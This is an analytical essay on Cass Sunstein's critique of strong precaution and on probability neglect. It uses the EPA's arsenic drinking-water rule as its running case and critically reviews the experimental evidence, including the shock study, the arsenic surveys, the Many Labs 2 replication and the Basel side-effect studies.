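# Probability neglect and the cost-benefit critique of worst-case precaution

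## Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and the dispute between them

Regulators often have to decide about a hazard before anyone knows how much harm it does. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for that situation that share the idea that a regulator should not wait for proof of harm before protecting people. Under cost-benefit analysis, the main rival, the regulator lists what each option would gain and lose, usually in money, weights each item by its probability, and picks the option with the best balance. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued since the early 2000s that the stronger forms of precaution fail. Part of his case concerns probability neglect, which means judging a risk by how bad the outcome would be while giving too little weight to how likely it is. Defenders of precaution answer that cost-benefit analysis also fails, most seriously when nobody knows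 the probabilities.

### Two ways to set a limit on arsenic

Arsenic occurs naturally in rock and soil and gets into ground water. Studies link drinking it for years to cancers of the bladder, lung and skin, among other diseases. For decades the legal limit in the United States was 50 parts per billion (ppb). That limit dated from 1975, before arsenic was classified as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. In 1996 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise it. According to EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History*, the agency proposed 5 ppb in June 2000, asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20 ppb, and adopted 10 ppb in January 2001. Two months later it reopened the question and called in three expert panels, and that October it kept the limit at 10 ppb.

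Arsenic causes cancer at high doses, and nobody has established a safe dose. A precautionary regulator therefore treats every dose as dangerous and asks only how far treatment plants can lower the arsenic level. EPA concluded that they could lower it to 3 ppb. The agency also set an unenforceable health goal of zero, which follows from the same reasoning but ignores what treatment plants can achieve.

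A cost-benefit regulator compares the costs and benefits of each reduction in the limit on arsenic in drinking water. According to EPA's *Technical Fact Sheet* (2001), going from 50 to 10 ppb costs about $181 million a year, nearly all of it for treatment, and prevents 21 to 30 deaths a year from bladder and lung cancer, along with some nonfatal cancers. To compare deaths with dollars, the agency needs a dollar value for preventing a death. American agencies usually base this on willingness to pay, the most that people would pay to remove or reduce a risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $61 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6.1 million to prevent one death, which is the EPA figure that Sunstein reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. EPA estimated the total value of the benefits it could price at between $140 million and $198 million a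 year. It could not price others, such as fewer cases of heart disease and diabetes.

The cost falls within the range of the benefits that were given a dollar value, so on those benefits alone the 10 ppb rule could produce a modest gain or a modest loss. A break-even analysis finds how large a benefit must be to cover a measure's cost. If each death prevented is valued at $6.1 million, the rule must prevent about 30 deaths a year for that benefit alone to cover its cost. EPA's estimate reaches that number only at its top end, and the agency relied on benefits without a dollar value to make up the rest. It rejected a 3 ppb limit because it judged the extra cost too high for the added benefit.

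Cost-benefit analysis looks like the more careful method, but its estimates can vary widely. Using the same evidence, Sunstein (2001), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, found that reasonable assumptions could put the lives saved anywhere from 0 to 112 a year and the benefits anywhere from nothing to $560 million. He concluded that EPA had no obviously right decision. A rival analysis, *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, put the costs above the benefits by about $190 million a year, which is more than EPA's entire estimate of the cost. Critics have used Sunstein's result against his own method. Center for Progressive Reform's *Fiddling While Rome Burns* describes his article as a manual for getting almost any answer one likes out of a cost-benefit analysis. That is unfair to his purpose, since he was warning lawyers and courts about the problem, but it is hard to dismiss as a reading of the numbers, because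 the break-even point of 30 deaths lies well inside his range.

The science has also changed since then. EPA began reassessing arsenic in 2003 and published the final *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* in 2025. *Inorganic Arsenic Human Health Toxicity Update* (Meyers, Griffin and Lynch, 2025) reports that the agency's new cancer slope factor, which measures the added cancer risk per unit of daily dose, is 32, up from 1.5. EPA made a separate risk assessment for the 2001 rule, so that rule's estimated benefits cannot simply be multiplied by twenty-one, but the revision favours a stricter limit. Politics may push the other way. In May 2026 EPA's deputy administrator told the agency's offices to review how they had used toxicity assessments from the program that produced the arsenic review. Environmental scientists quoted in Salon's *A huge setback* (2026) thought this could affect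 the arsenic limit. EPA's press office replied that the directive would not put people at risk.

Another objection to the cost-benefit regulator would hold even if every number were exact. Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that a business cannot justify doing $1 of harm to a stranger it will not compensate because preventing the harm would have cost it $2. On his account, EPA accepted a certain number of cancer deaths from arsenic to spare water suppliers an expense. The principle is persuasive where one party profits and another gets sick, but arsenic is an odd example because the people who drink the water also pay to clean it. They pay about $32 a year in the average affected household and $162 to $327 in the smallest systems, where fewer customers share the cost.

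Precaution has a problem too, because reducing one risk can create or increase another. This is called a risk-risk tradeoff, and a regulator who considers only the risk being reduced will miss it. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA in 2001, said that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water had already closed some water companies in the West and Midwest and left their customers to dig private wells, where the water was worse.

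### Expected value, and four states of knowledge

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a 2003 article, compares two losses:

- A certain loss of $20: 1 × $20 = $20.00
- A 1 percent chance of losing $1,980: 0.01 × $1,980 = $19.80

The gamble has a slightly better expected value, but most people would take the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. Someone who pays twenty cents extra to avoid a small chance of a large loss isn't necessarily neglecting probability, since they can know the odds and simply dislike the gamble. Someone who neglected probability would pay about the same amount whether the chance was 1 percent or one in a million.

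The same calculation applies to lives. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one death. Sunstein says such a danger deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. At $6.1 million a life, the arithmetic alone would justify spending about $6.1 million to remove it. The calculation doesn't settle whether a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once deserves more than the same number of scattered deaths.

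All of this requires a probability to multiply by, and regulators often lack one. Economists use "risk" in a narrow sense for the case in which the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under Knightian uncertainty, which takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, she knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under bounded uncertainty she knows that a probability lies within some range, say between 1 and 10 percent, and knows nothing more about it. Under ignorance she does not even have a full list of the outcomes. (In ordinary speech, and in most of the writing about precaution, "risk" covers all four.)

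The 2001 arsenic decision came closest to bounded uncertainty, at least for someone who accepted the range of 0 to 112 lives saved and had no reason to favour the middle of it. The officials who chose 50 ppb in 1975 may have been nearer to ignorance, if cancer was missing from their list of possible outcomes. The differences matter because expected value gives a single answer under risk, a range of answers under bounded uncertainty, and none under Knightian uncertainty, where the case for some other rule is strongest.

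### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution entered environmental policy in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, then spread through treaties and declarations. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) counted at least twenty definitions, which are inconsistent with one another. Most of the dispute is about the difference between two of them.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard text for the weak precautionary principle. The governments at Rio agreed to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". They declared that when the possible damage is "serious or irreversible", a government should not cite scientific uncertainty as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle leaves open how much protection to require, so EPA could accept it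 and still choose 10 ppb.

Sunstein does not object to this version. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people demand certainty before they will pay for any precaution. In a poll from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it was a problem. He is also mostly content with the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which adopted the precautionary principle and also asked for an examination of costs and benefits.

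The strong precautionary principle requires that an activity that may cause serious harm be restricted until it is shown to be safe. Its best-known source is a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text differs from Rio in several ways. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not mention cost, and it places the "burden of proof" on whoever proposes an activity instead of on the public.

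The strength of this requirement depends on what the proponent has to prove, which the participants did not specify in their statement. In its own announcement, the network said more bluntly that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Other advocates demanded full proof of safety. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that decisions should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

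Sunstein quotes the Wingspread text twice in his 2003 article. The first time he drops the word "fully", which makes the participants sound more willing to act without evidence than they were. Both quotations omit the ending, reprinted in IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which calls for an open and democratic process with "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action". "No action" probably means not going ahead with the activity, as it does in environmental impact statements. Still, a regulator who examined the full range of alternatives for arsenic would come across the private wells. The closing sentence therefore weakens Sunstein's criticism but does not fully answer it, because it does not explain how to choose among alternatives that all carry some danger.

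For his argument, Sunstein uses a version of the precautionary principle somewhat stronger than the Wingspread text. Under this version, once a risk passes a low threshold of scientific plausibility, there is a presumption in favour of stringent controls, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He thinks many of the principle's keenest supporters hold this view. Many other positions lie between this one and the Rio Declaration. Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, describes one that would require the best available technology for any activity of uncertain but possibly serious danger, unless its supporters can show that the risk is negligible. For arsenic, that would mean a limit of 3 ppb. Another version Stewart describes requires a margin of safety below the lowest level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, but this gives no guidance if scientists predict some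 harm at every level.

### The critique and its three claims

The argument that safety measures can cause harm predates Sunstein's version of it. Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that attempts to secure safety may increase danger. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener edited *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection on risk-risk tradeoffs, and in 1996 Frank Cross published an article on the "paradoxical perils" of the precautionary principle. In January 2002 Graham spoke at a conference on behalf of the United States government and said it regarded a universal precautionary principle as mythical, "like a unicorn".

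Cross thought that the precautionary principle led regulators in perverse directions. Sunstein argued in the 2003 article that it gives them no guidance, and he listed five reasons people fail to notice this. One is probability neglect. The others are loss aversion (disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain), a belief that nature is benign, the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), and a failure to follow the effects of a regulation through the whole system.

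Sunstein published an article devoted to probability neglect in 2002. In 2003 he declined to offer a replacement for the precautionary principle, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, to be used alongside ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He developed it further in a 2006 article on irreversible and catastrophic harms and in the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

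Out of this work come three claims:

1. The psychological claim is that when people picture a vivid worst case they give too little weight to its probability, and that this helps to explain why strong precaution appeals to them.
2. The logical claim is that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of the kind that the principle forbids.
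3. The constructive claim is that a narrower principle, for catastrophic or irreversible harms, can still justify paying for special precautions.

Sunstein argues that people neglect probabilities, that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, and that a narrower principle should guard against catastrophe. He presents these claims together, but each can be true while the others are false. Even if people weighed probabilities perfectly, a rule against every possible harm would still condemn both a lax arsenic limit, because of the cancers, and a strict one, because it could lead people to use contaminated private wells. If somebody repaired the strong principle so that it did give guidance, perhaps by ranking harms by severity, people in experiments would neglect probabilities as much as before. Someone could also accept the first two claims but reject the narrower principle because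 guarding against one catastrophe can help to bring on another. And someone could want special protection against catastrophe while believing that the public handles odds well enough and that the people at Wingspread were right.

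## What probability neglect is and what the experiments show

Sunstein's psychological claim is the easiest of his three to test, because a researcher can vary the stated probability and see whether people respond. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome and give too little thought to how likely it is. He writes that large differences in probability often still change people's decisions, but that when emotions run high the effect is "far less than the standard theory predicts".

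The standard theory predicts that the amount someone will pay to remove a small risk rises nearly in proportion to the risk. An experiment on probability neglect needs at least two probabilities, because someone who pays a large amount to avoid a single gamble may simply dislike it. To test the role of emotion, the experiment must also compare an affect-rich outcome, one that arouses strong feeling, with a duller one.

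Sunstein claims that people respond too weakly to differences in probability, and that strong emotion weakens the response further. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Sunstein distinguishes probability neglect from the availability heuristic. After a plane crash, a traveller who relies on the heuristic overestimates the chance of another crash because the last one comes easily to mind, and then acts reasonably on that mistaken estimate. People can neglect probability even when their estimate is accurate. Sunstein describes some who refuse to fly after a crash even though they admit that the risk is tiny.

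Sunstein concedes that it is often hard to tell whether probability neglect or availability is at work, and some of his own evidence has this problem. Johnson and colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than against all causes, which would include terrorism. Sunstein thinks the word calls up images of disaster that stop people from thinking about probability. But the images could just as well make an attack seem more likely, which would be availability.

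Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers another explanation for weak responses to probability. In this theory, people act on a "decision weight" instead of the actual probability. The weights are too high for small probabilities, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and they change too little across the middle of the range. But the weight depends only on the probability, so a 1 percent chance of a fine and a 1 percent chance of a painful shock get the same weight. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that prospect theory alone gives no reason to expect people's sensitivity to probability to change dramatically with the nature of a risk or the wording of its description.

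People may also find small numbers hard to evaluate, which would explain the neglect without any appeal to emotion. Few people have a feel for how a 1 in 100,000 risk differs from a 1 in 600,000 risk, and someone who sees only one of those numbers can do little more than think of it as small.

### Small probabilities without strong feeling

Much of the evidence Sunstein collects concerns small numbers rather than strong feelings. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people what they would pay for insurance against unlikely losses. The average amount was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, and it hardly differed among risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each participant considered only one risk, so the difficulty of evaluating small numbers could explain the whole result.

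That excuse is weaker when the same people see several risks side by side, yet much of the insensitivity remains. In a national survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, over 40 percent of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large change in the risk of death. In a later study, people would pay only 20 percent more to cut the risk of a serious road injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although standard theory predicts they would pay three times as much. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less money for larger reductions in risk.

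People also make the opposite error and treat a small risk as zero. McClelland and colleagues found that answers about insurance against unlikely hazards fell into two clusters. Below some threshold of probability, people would pay nothing or almost nothing, and above it they would pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 100.

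Sunstein thinks an individual may sensibly ignore a very small risk but a regulator should not, because a 1 in 500,000 risk to each of 200 million people means about 400 victims. Neglect can also lead to underreaction when the probability is high. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, note that someone who is sure a disaster will happen anyway will undervalue a measure that makes it less likely. Probability neglect is therefore not the same as overreaction.

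### The shock and the fine

The best-known evidence about emotion comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some participants the bad outcome was a $20 penalty. For others it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Some had a 1 percent chance of the bad outcome and others a 99 percent chance. (A further group faced certainty.) Sunstein reports the median payments:

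| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.43 |

The probability rose 99-fold. The payment rose 18-fold for the penalty and by less than half for the shock.

Even the people who faced the penalty departed from expected value. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, which is five times the expected cost of 20 cents. In 2002 Sunstein called the $1 and $18 consistent with the standard model, but in the working paper he and Zeckhauser say that a fully rational response would have produced a ratio much greater than 18. Small probabilities therefore got too much weight in both rows, as prospect theory predicts, but the theory does not predict the difference between the rows.

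A formula from the later version of prospect theory shows how large that difference is. The decision weight *w* for a probability *p* is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability, and δ sets the overall height of the curve. If both equal 1, then w(p) = p, so each weight equals the actual probability. As γ falls towards 0, every probability short of certainty gets nearly the same weight. With δ set to 1, the weight on a 99 percent chance is 99^γ times the weight on a 1 percent chance. If payments are proportional to weights, the penalty's ratio of 18 implies a γ of about 0.63, an ordinary degree of distortion. The shock's ratio of 1.43 implies a γ of about 0.08. On these assumptions, the people who faced the shock acted as if a 1 percent chance were 41 percent and a 99 percent chance were 59 percent.

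Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the weighting curve has a more pronounced S-shape for affect-rich outcomes, so that people react more strongly to any departure from impossibility or certainty, and less to changes in between. They did not say that people neglect probability, but Sunstein took the same numbers as the clearest demonstration of neglect. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart at a γ of 0.08.

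Difficulty with small numbers does not explain this result well, since people can easily tell 1 percent from 99 percent. But the payments were hypothetical, and nobody received a shock. Each person also saw only one probability, and a shock has no obvious price. So participants may have picked a modest sum that seemed reasonable for avoiding something unpleasant, without thinking much about the odds.

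### The arsenic experiments

Sunstein ran his own experiment about the EPA's arsenic decision on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with choices of $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more. He randomly divided the students into four groups, two of which considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and two a risk of 1 in 100,000. For each risk, one group read a plain description of the cancer, and the other read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment in 2008 with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives mean payments, with medians in brackets.

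| School and cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59.21 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk roughly doubled the average payment across both descriptions, from $104 to $221. The difference was statistically significant but far short of the tenfold rise that standard theory predicts. This is good evidence that the students responded weakly to probability.

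The evidence that emotion reduced the response to probability is much weaker. The mean payment rose by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the vivid one. This interaction between emotion and probability would distinguish Sunstein's idea from prospect theory, but it was not statistically significant. Sunstein acknowledges this, though he calls the pattern "highly suggestive" because it agrees with other findings. Payments were also higher overall with the vivid description, at $188 compared with $130, but that difference was not significant either.

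The interaction looks stronger in percentages than in dollars. The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by nearly the same amount with both descriptions, $123 with the plain one and $108 with the vivid one. Students who added about $50 for a horrible disease, whatever its probability, would have produced figures close to these. Sunstein could fairly call that flat extra payment a mild form of neglect, since it ought to shrink when the risk does. But he writes of emotion crowding out thoughts of probability, which is a different effect.

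The answer scale was also a problem. At the EPA's value of $6.1 million for preventing a death, eliminating a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of dying is worth $6.10, but a student who agreed with the EPA had to choose between $0 and $25. The scale's top option was "$800 or more", yet the vivid group's mean of $133 for the smaller risk would have had to rise to $1,330 for the larger one to stay in proportion to the risk.

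The Harvard results fit Sunstein's prediction better. The mean payment rose about fourfold from the smaller risk to the larger with the plain description, but only 18 percent with the vivid one. With the vivid description, the median payment was higher for the smaller risk. But the four groups had between 13 and 20 students each, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein did not report a significance test for the interaction.

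Later summaries stated the result more firmly. In the abstract of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) state that willingness to pay to avoid the vividly described cancer "did not vary despite a 10-fold variation in risk". The Chicago medians, both $100, support this claim, but the means do not, because the mean for the larger risk was 81 percent higher. Sunstein had warned in 2002 that readers should interpret the medians with caution because the scale offered so few answers, but he and Zeckhauser gave only the medians when they described the Chicago experiment in *Dreadful Possibilities*.

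The same abstract reports that the price people would accept for an electric shock "did not vary between a 1 and 100% chance". This result comes from the researchers' own revised shock experiment, which *Dreadful Possibilities* describes more carefully as finding no significant difference. That is a much weaker claim, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

### Outrage and worry

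Peter Sandman and colleagues studied outrage instead of fear by comparing people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with their reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. People reacted no more strongly to nuclear waste when the risk was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 1,000,000, but a large difference in probability had a significant effect on their reactions to radon. When the risks were identical, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat and were much more inclined to act against it. The team calculated that outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After the researchers explained the risks by comparing them with normal levels, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference.

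These are the most striking numbers in the literature, but they are easy to misread. If people hardly respond to probability in the first place, then almost anything they do respond to will look equivalent to an enormous change in probability. The figure of 4,000 may therefore owe as much to the weakness of people's response to the odds as to the strength of their outrage. Nuclear waste also differs from radon in that somebody is to blame for it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention the possibility that people want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that has little to do with the probability of harm. Such people might understand the odds perfectly well. (Whether their reaction would be a mistake is a separate question.)

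Other experiments suggest that feelings respond less to probability than decisions do. When people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock, their bodily reactions varied with the shock's intensity but not its probability. In a 1975 experiment, heart rates were the same whether the chance of a shock was 50 or 100 percent. In another study, people named the most they would pay for risky investments. Their prices changed with the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly changed. Sunstein accepts that people in this study could worry without regard to the odds and still consider them when deciding, but he thinks that when emotions are intense, probability influences neither worry nor behaviour.

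### The replication of the kiss study

In their 2001 article, Rottenstreich and Hsee also studied a pleasant outcome, asking 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite movie star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35 percent preferred the kiss, but 70 percent did when each had only a 1 percent chance. The researchers reasoned that a slim chance of money is worth little, while a slim chance of something exciting keeps much of its appeal.

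Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this study with 7,218 participants in *Many Labs 2*, which retested 28 psychological findings around the world. The researchers fixed their methods in advance and had them peer reviewed. This time, 51 percent preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely. The difference was statistically significant but small, and in the opposite direction to the original. The effect in standard deviation units (Cohen's d) was -0.08, compared with 0.74 in 2001. The original result had never been secure, because with 40 participants its 95 percent confidence interval ran from just above zero to 1.74.

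This counts against Sunstein's account because the kiss study directly tested whether emotion changes the response to probability. He cannot set it aside as a study of hope, since he applies his argument to hope as well as fear and uses lotteries as an example. Still, Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study, which he relies on most. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 2* as the only replication of the 2001 article and marks it as failed. On that record, no one has tried to replicate the $7 and $10 results directly. The closest attempt is the revised experiment by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, who already held the theory.

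### Choices between side effects

The best later evidence comes from experiments at the University of Basel, with a design that solves several of the earlier problems. In 2014 Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, compared each participant's choices about unpleasant drug side effects with the same person's choices about money. First they asked what the participant would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. Then they offered choices between two drugs, each with some chance of causing a side effect. Finally they offered the same choices with each side effect replaced by the sum that the participant had named. (Half the participants made the money choices first.)

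Suppose a woman would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. By her own prices the expected cost of drug A is 3 francs and that of drug B is 2.50, so expected value favours drug B. If she ignores the probabilities and compares only the outcomes, she will choose drug A, because she minds fever less. That is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Pachur and colleagues use its other name, minimax.)

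Participants reversed their choice between the two versions in 46 percent of the problems in the first study and 43 percent in the third. In the second study, which used pleasant outcomes such as a hotel room with a sea view, they did so in 37 percent. Pachur and colleagues then worked out which rule best fitted each person's choices. For the pleasant outcomes, the rule that ignores probability was to pick the option with the best possible outcome.

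| Study | Participants | Expected value fits best: money / affect-rich | Outcomes alone fit best: money / affect-rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, side effects | 40 | 60% / 30% | 5% / 45% |
| 2, hotel amenities | 80 | 94% / 59% | 4% / 39% |
| 3, side effects | 96 | 73% / 20% | 21% / 76% |

The direction of these reversals is hard to explain by chance. In the two side-effect studies, when someone reversed and the rules disagreed, the choices matched expected value when the outcome was money and maximin when it was a side effect in 86 percent of cases. People answering carelessly could reverse this often, since two unrelated sets of random choices would disagree half the time, but they would reverse in either direction.

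In the third study, the researchers hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes people clicked. On average, participants clicked on outcomes 5.58 times and probabilities 5.53 times per money problem, compared with 4.46 and 4.00 times per side-effect problem. People looked up probabilities less often when the outcomes were unpleasant, as Sunstein would expect, but they also looked up the outcomes less often. The share of clicks that went to probabilities fell only from about 50 percent to 47 percent. Many participants who seemed to ignore the odds when choosing must therefore have seen them first.

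A rival explanation is that people find it easier to multiply a probability by a sum of money than by a headache. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that most non-monetary outcomes are not numbers and do not combine easily with probabilities, so emotion may matter little. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this idea on 82 people with 44 pairs of problems, each with a side-effect version and a money version. Showing half the participants their own price beside each side effect, as in "fever (15 francs)", made no detectable difference. Overall, participants chose the same option in both versions only 55 percent of the time, and their odds of choosing the option with the better expected value were about twice as high for money.

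Suter and colleagues tested whether affect-rich outcomes lead people to distort probabilities or to ignore them, a question Pachur and colleagues had not been able to settle. When Pachur and colleagues fitted the weighting formula to the combined choices of all participants, γ fell to 0.001 for side effects, compared with 0.34 and 0.60 for money. At 0.001, the formula gives nearly the same weight to every probability, so it predicts nearly the same choices as maximin, and the two models fitted equally well. Suter and colleagues gave each person more problems, which let them compare the models one participant at a time. Prospect theory best described a large majority of participants for money, but the proportion best described by maximin was substantially higher for side effects than for money. This supports the view that some people neglect probabilities when they choose, though others continued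 to weigh the odds.

The difference matters to anyone who explains risks to the public. If people give small probabilities too much weight, drawing their attention away from the numbers may help. If they ignore probabilities, the numbers need more emphasis, perhaps with diagrams that show how many people in a thousand will suffer the harm.

The Basel experiments also have limits. The researchers deliberately chose problems in which the rules would often disagree, so a reversal rate of about 45 percent is weak evidence of how often emotion changes ordinary decisions. Most participants were students, and none had to take the drugs. The difference in feeling was also modest. In the experiment by Suter and colleagues, participants rated how upset they would be on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.3 for the side effects and 5.7 for the equivalent sums of money. It would be surprising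 if that gap alone reversed nearly half of people's choices. Something about health other than the feeling it arouses and its lack of a price may also lead people to ignore the odds.

### Which parts of the claim are well supported

Studies of hypothetical payments provide good evidence that people respond too weakly to differences among small probabilities. This holds for road accidents, insurance and arsenic, and when the same person considers several risks together. Prospect theory and the difficulty of understanding small numbers would lead us to expect this even if emotion played no role.

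It is less clear how far the weakness carries over to decisions involving real money. Sunstein expects markets to reduce it, because enough buyers and workers will notice differences in risk to affect prices and wages. Car prices do reflect differences in the chance of serious harm. An unpublished study he cites found that frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster. They would have to give up that money and time on many flights, which gives them a reason to think about the odds.

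The claim that strong emotion further weakens people's response to probability has moderate support for unpleasant outcomes. Most of that support comes from the Basel experiments, since Sunstein's arsenic study did not establish the effect and the shock study lacks a direct replication. The evidence for pleasant outcomes is mixed. The hotel study found more people ignoring probability, but the fitted value of γ was about the same for amenities as for money, and the far larger test by Klein and colleagues found no sign of the predicted effect. The data do not support the extreme version of the claim, in which frightened people pay the same whatever the odds.

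Sunstein argued that people who neglect probability demand laws against remote dangers and that governments then supply them, and he considered this political effect the most important one. In the experiments, people said what they would pay for their own safety, which gamble they would take, or how threatened they felt. None of the experiments tested whether people who ignore the odds when choosing a drug also ignore them when asking for a regulation that others must pay for.

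## Whether ignoring probabilities makes a fear mistaken

In his 2002 essay, Sunstein argues from the psychology of fear to the design of government in four steps:

1. Frightened people neglect probability.
2. They demand protection, and elected officials supply it.
3. As a result, the law spends too much on remote dangers.
4. Decisions about risk should therefore pass through institutions with some insulation from public alarm.

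The institutions he has in mind are specialists in executive agencies and reviewers such as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office he later ran that checks the costs and benefits of proposed rules. He writes that a democracy should respond to "people's reflective values, not to their blunders", and he wants these institutions to correct the public's factual errors without overruling its values.

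The experiments gave moderate support to the claim about frightened people. Some evidence that public worry influences the law comes from the EPA. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes the agency's comparison of public and expert concerns in the late 1980s. The public's five greatest health worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the EPA's own experts rated a high concern. The public ranked indoor radon and indoor air pollution last, while the experts rated both high. The EPA noticed that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list. But the comparison doesn't explain why the public worried about those things, so it can't show that neglecting probabilities was the cause.

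### Love Canal, Alar and terrorism

To connect neglect with actual laws, Sunstein relies on examples, and he admits that he "cannot demonstrate the point rigorously".

Love Canal is a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents learned in the late 1970s they were living beside a buried chemical dump. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which set up a programme to clean up abandoned waste sites. Sunstein says the government acted without examining how likely anyone was to fall ill. When the local health department published studies that found little evidence of harm, the numbers "had no meaning" for residents, according to their leader, Lois Gibbs. One mother looked at them, began to cry and said it was no wonder her children were sick. She may have misread the numbers, but she wasn't ignoring probability, because she took them as proof that the dump had made her children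 ill.

In the 2001 review, Sunstein gives another explanation for Superfund. He describes cascades, in which people adopt a fear because others hold it, or keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous. He says worries about reputation helped bring about the law. A legislator who votes for a clean-up because opposing it would look heartless may know the odds well.

Sunstein writes of the later clean-ups that the government still takes little account of the probability of significant harm, and he cites a chapter by James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi. But in an earlier footnote he cites the same pages for nearly the opposite criticism, that the EPA looked only at the probability of harm and ignored how many people faced it. Ignoring the number of people at risk would be a serious mistake, but it isn't probability neglect.

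A publicity campaign linked Alar, a pesticide used on apples, to cancer in children. Sunstein reports that the EPA's statements about the low probability of cancer did little to reduce the demand for action. But parents were hearing two accounts of the risk, and they may have believed the more alarming one. In an experiment by Viscusi, people who received conflicting information from industry and government gave more weight to the higher estimate of risk, whichever side it came from. Sunstein thinks probability neglect is one reason for this. Yet a parent who accepts the higher estimate has judged the probability, even if badly.

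The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed only a handful of people. The government spent heavily on protection, and private institutions told people to take extraordinary care when opening their mail. Sunstein calls both the public's fear and the response disproportionate, but in the same passage he says that extensive precautions may have been justified, because institutions "faced an unknown probability of a major health problem". These views are hard to reconcile, because nobody could say what response was proportionate without knowing the probability, and the number of past victims was a poor guide to what the sender would do next.

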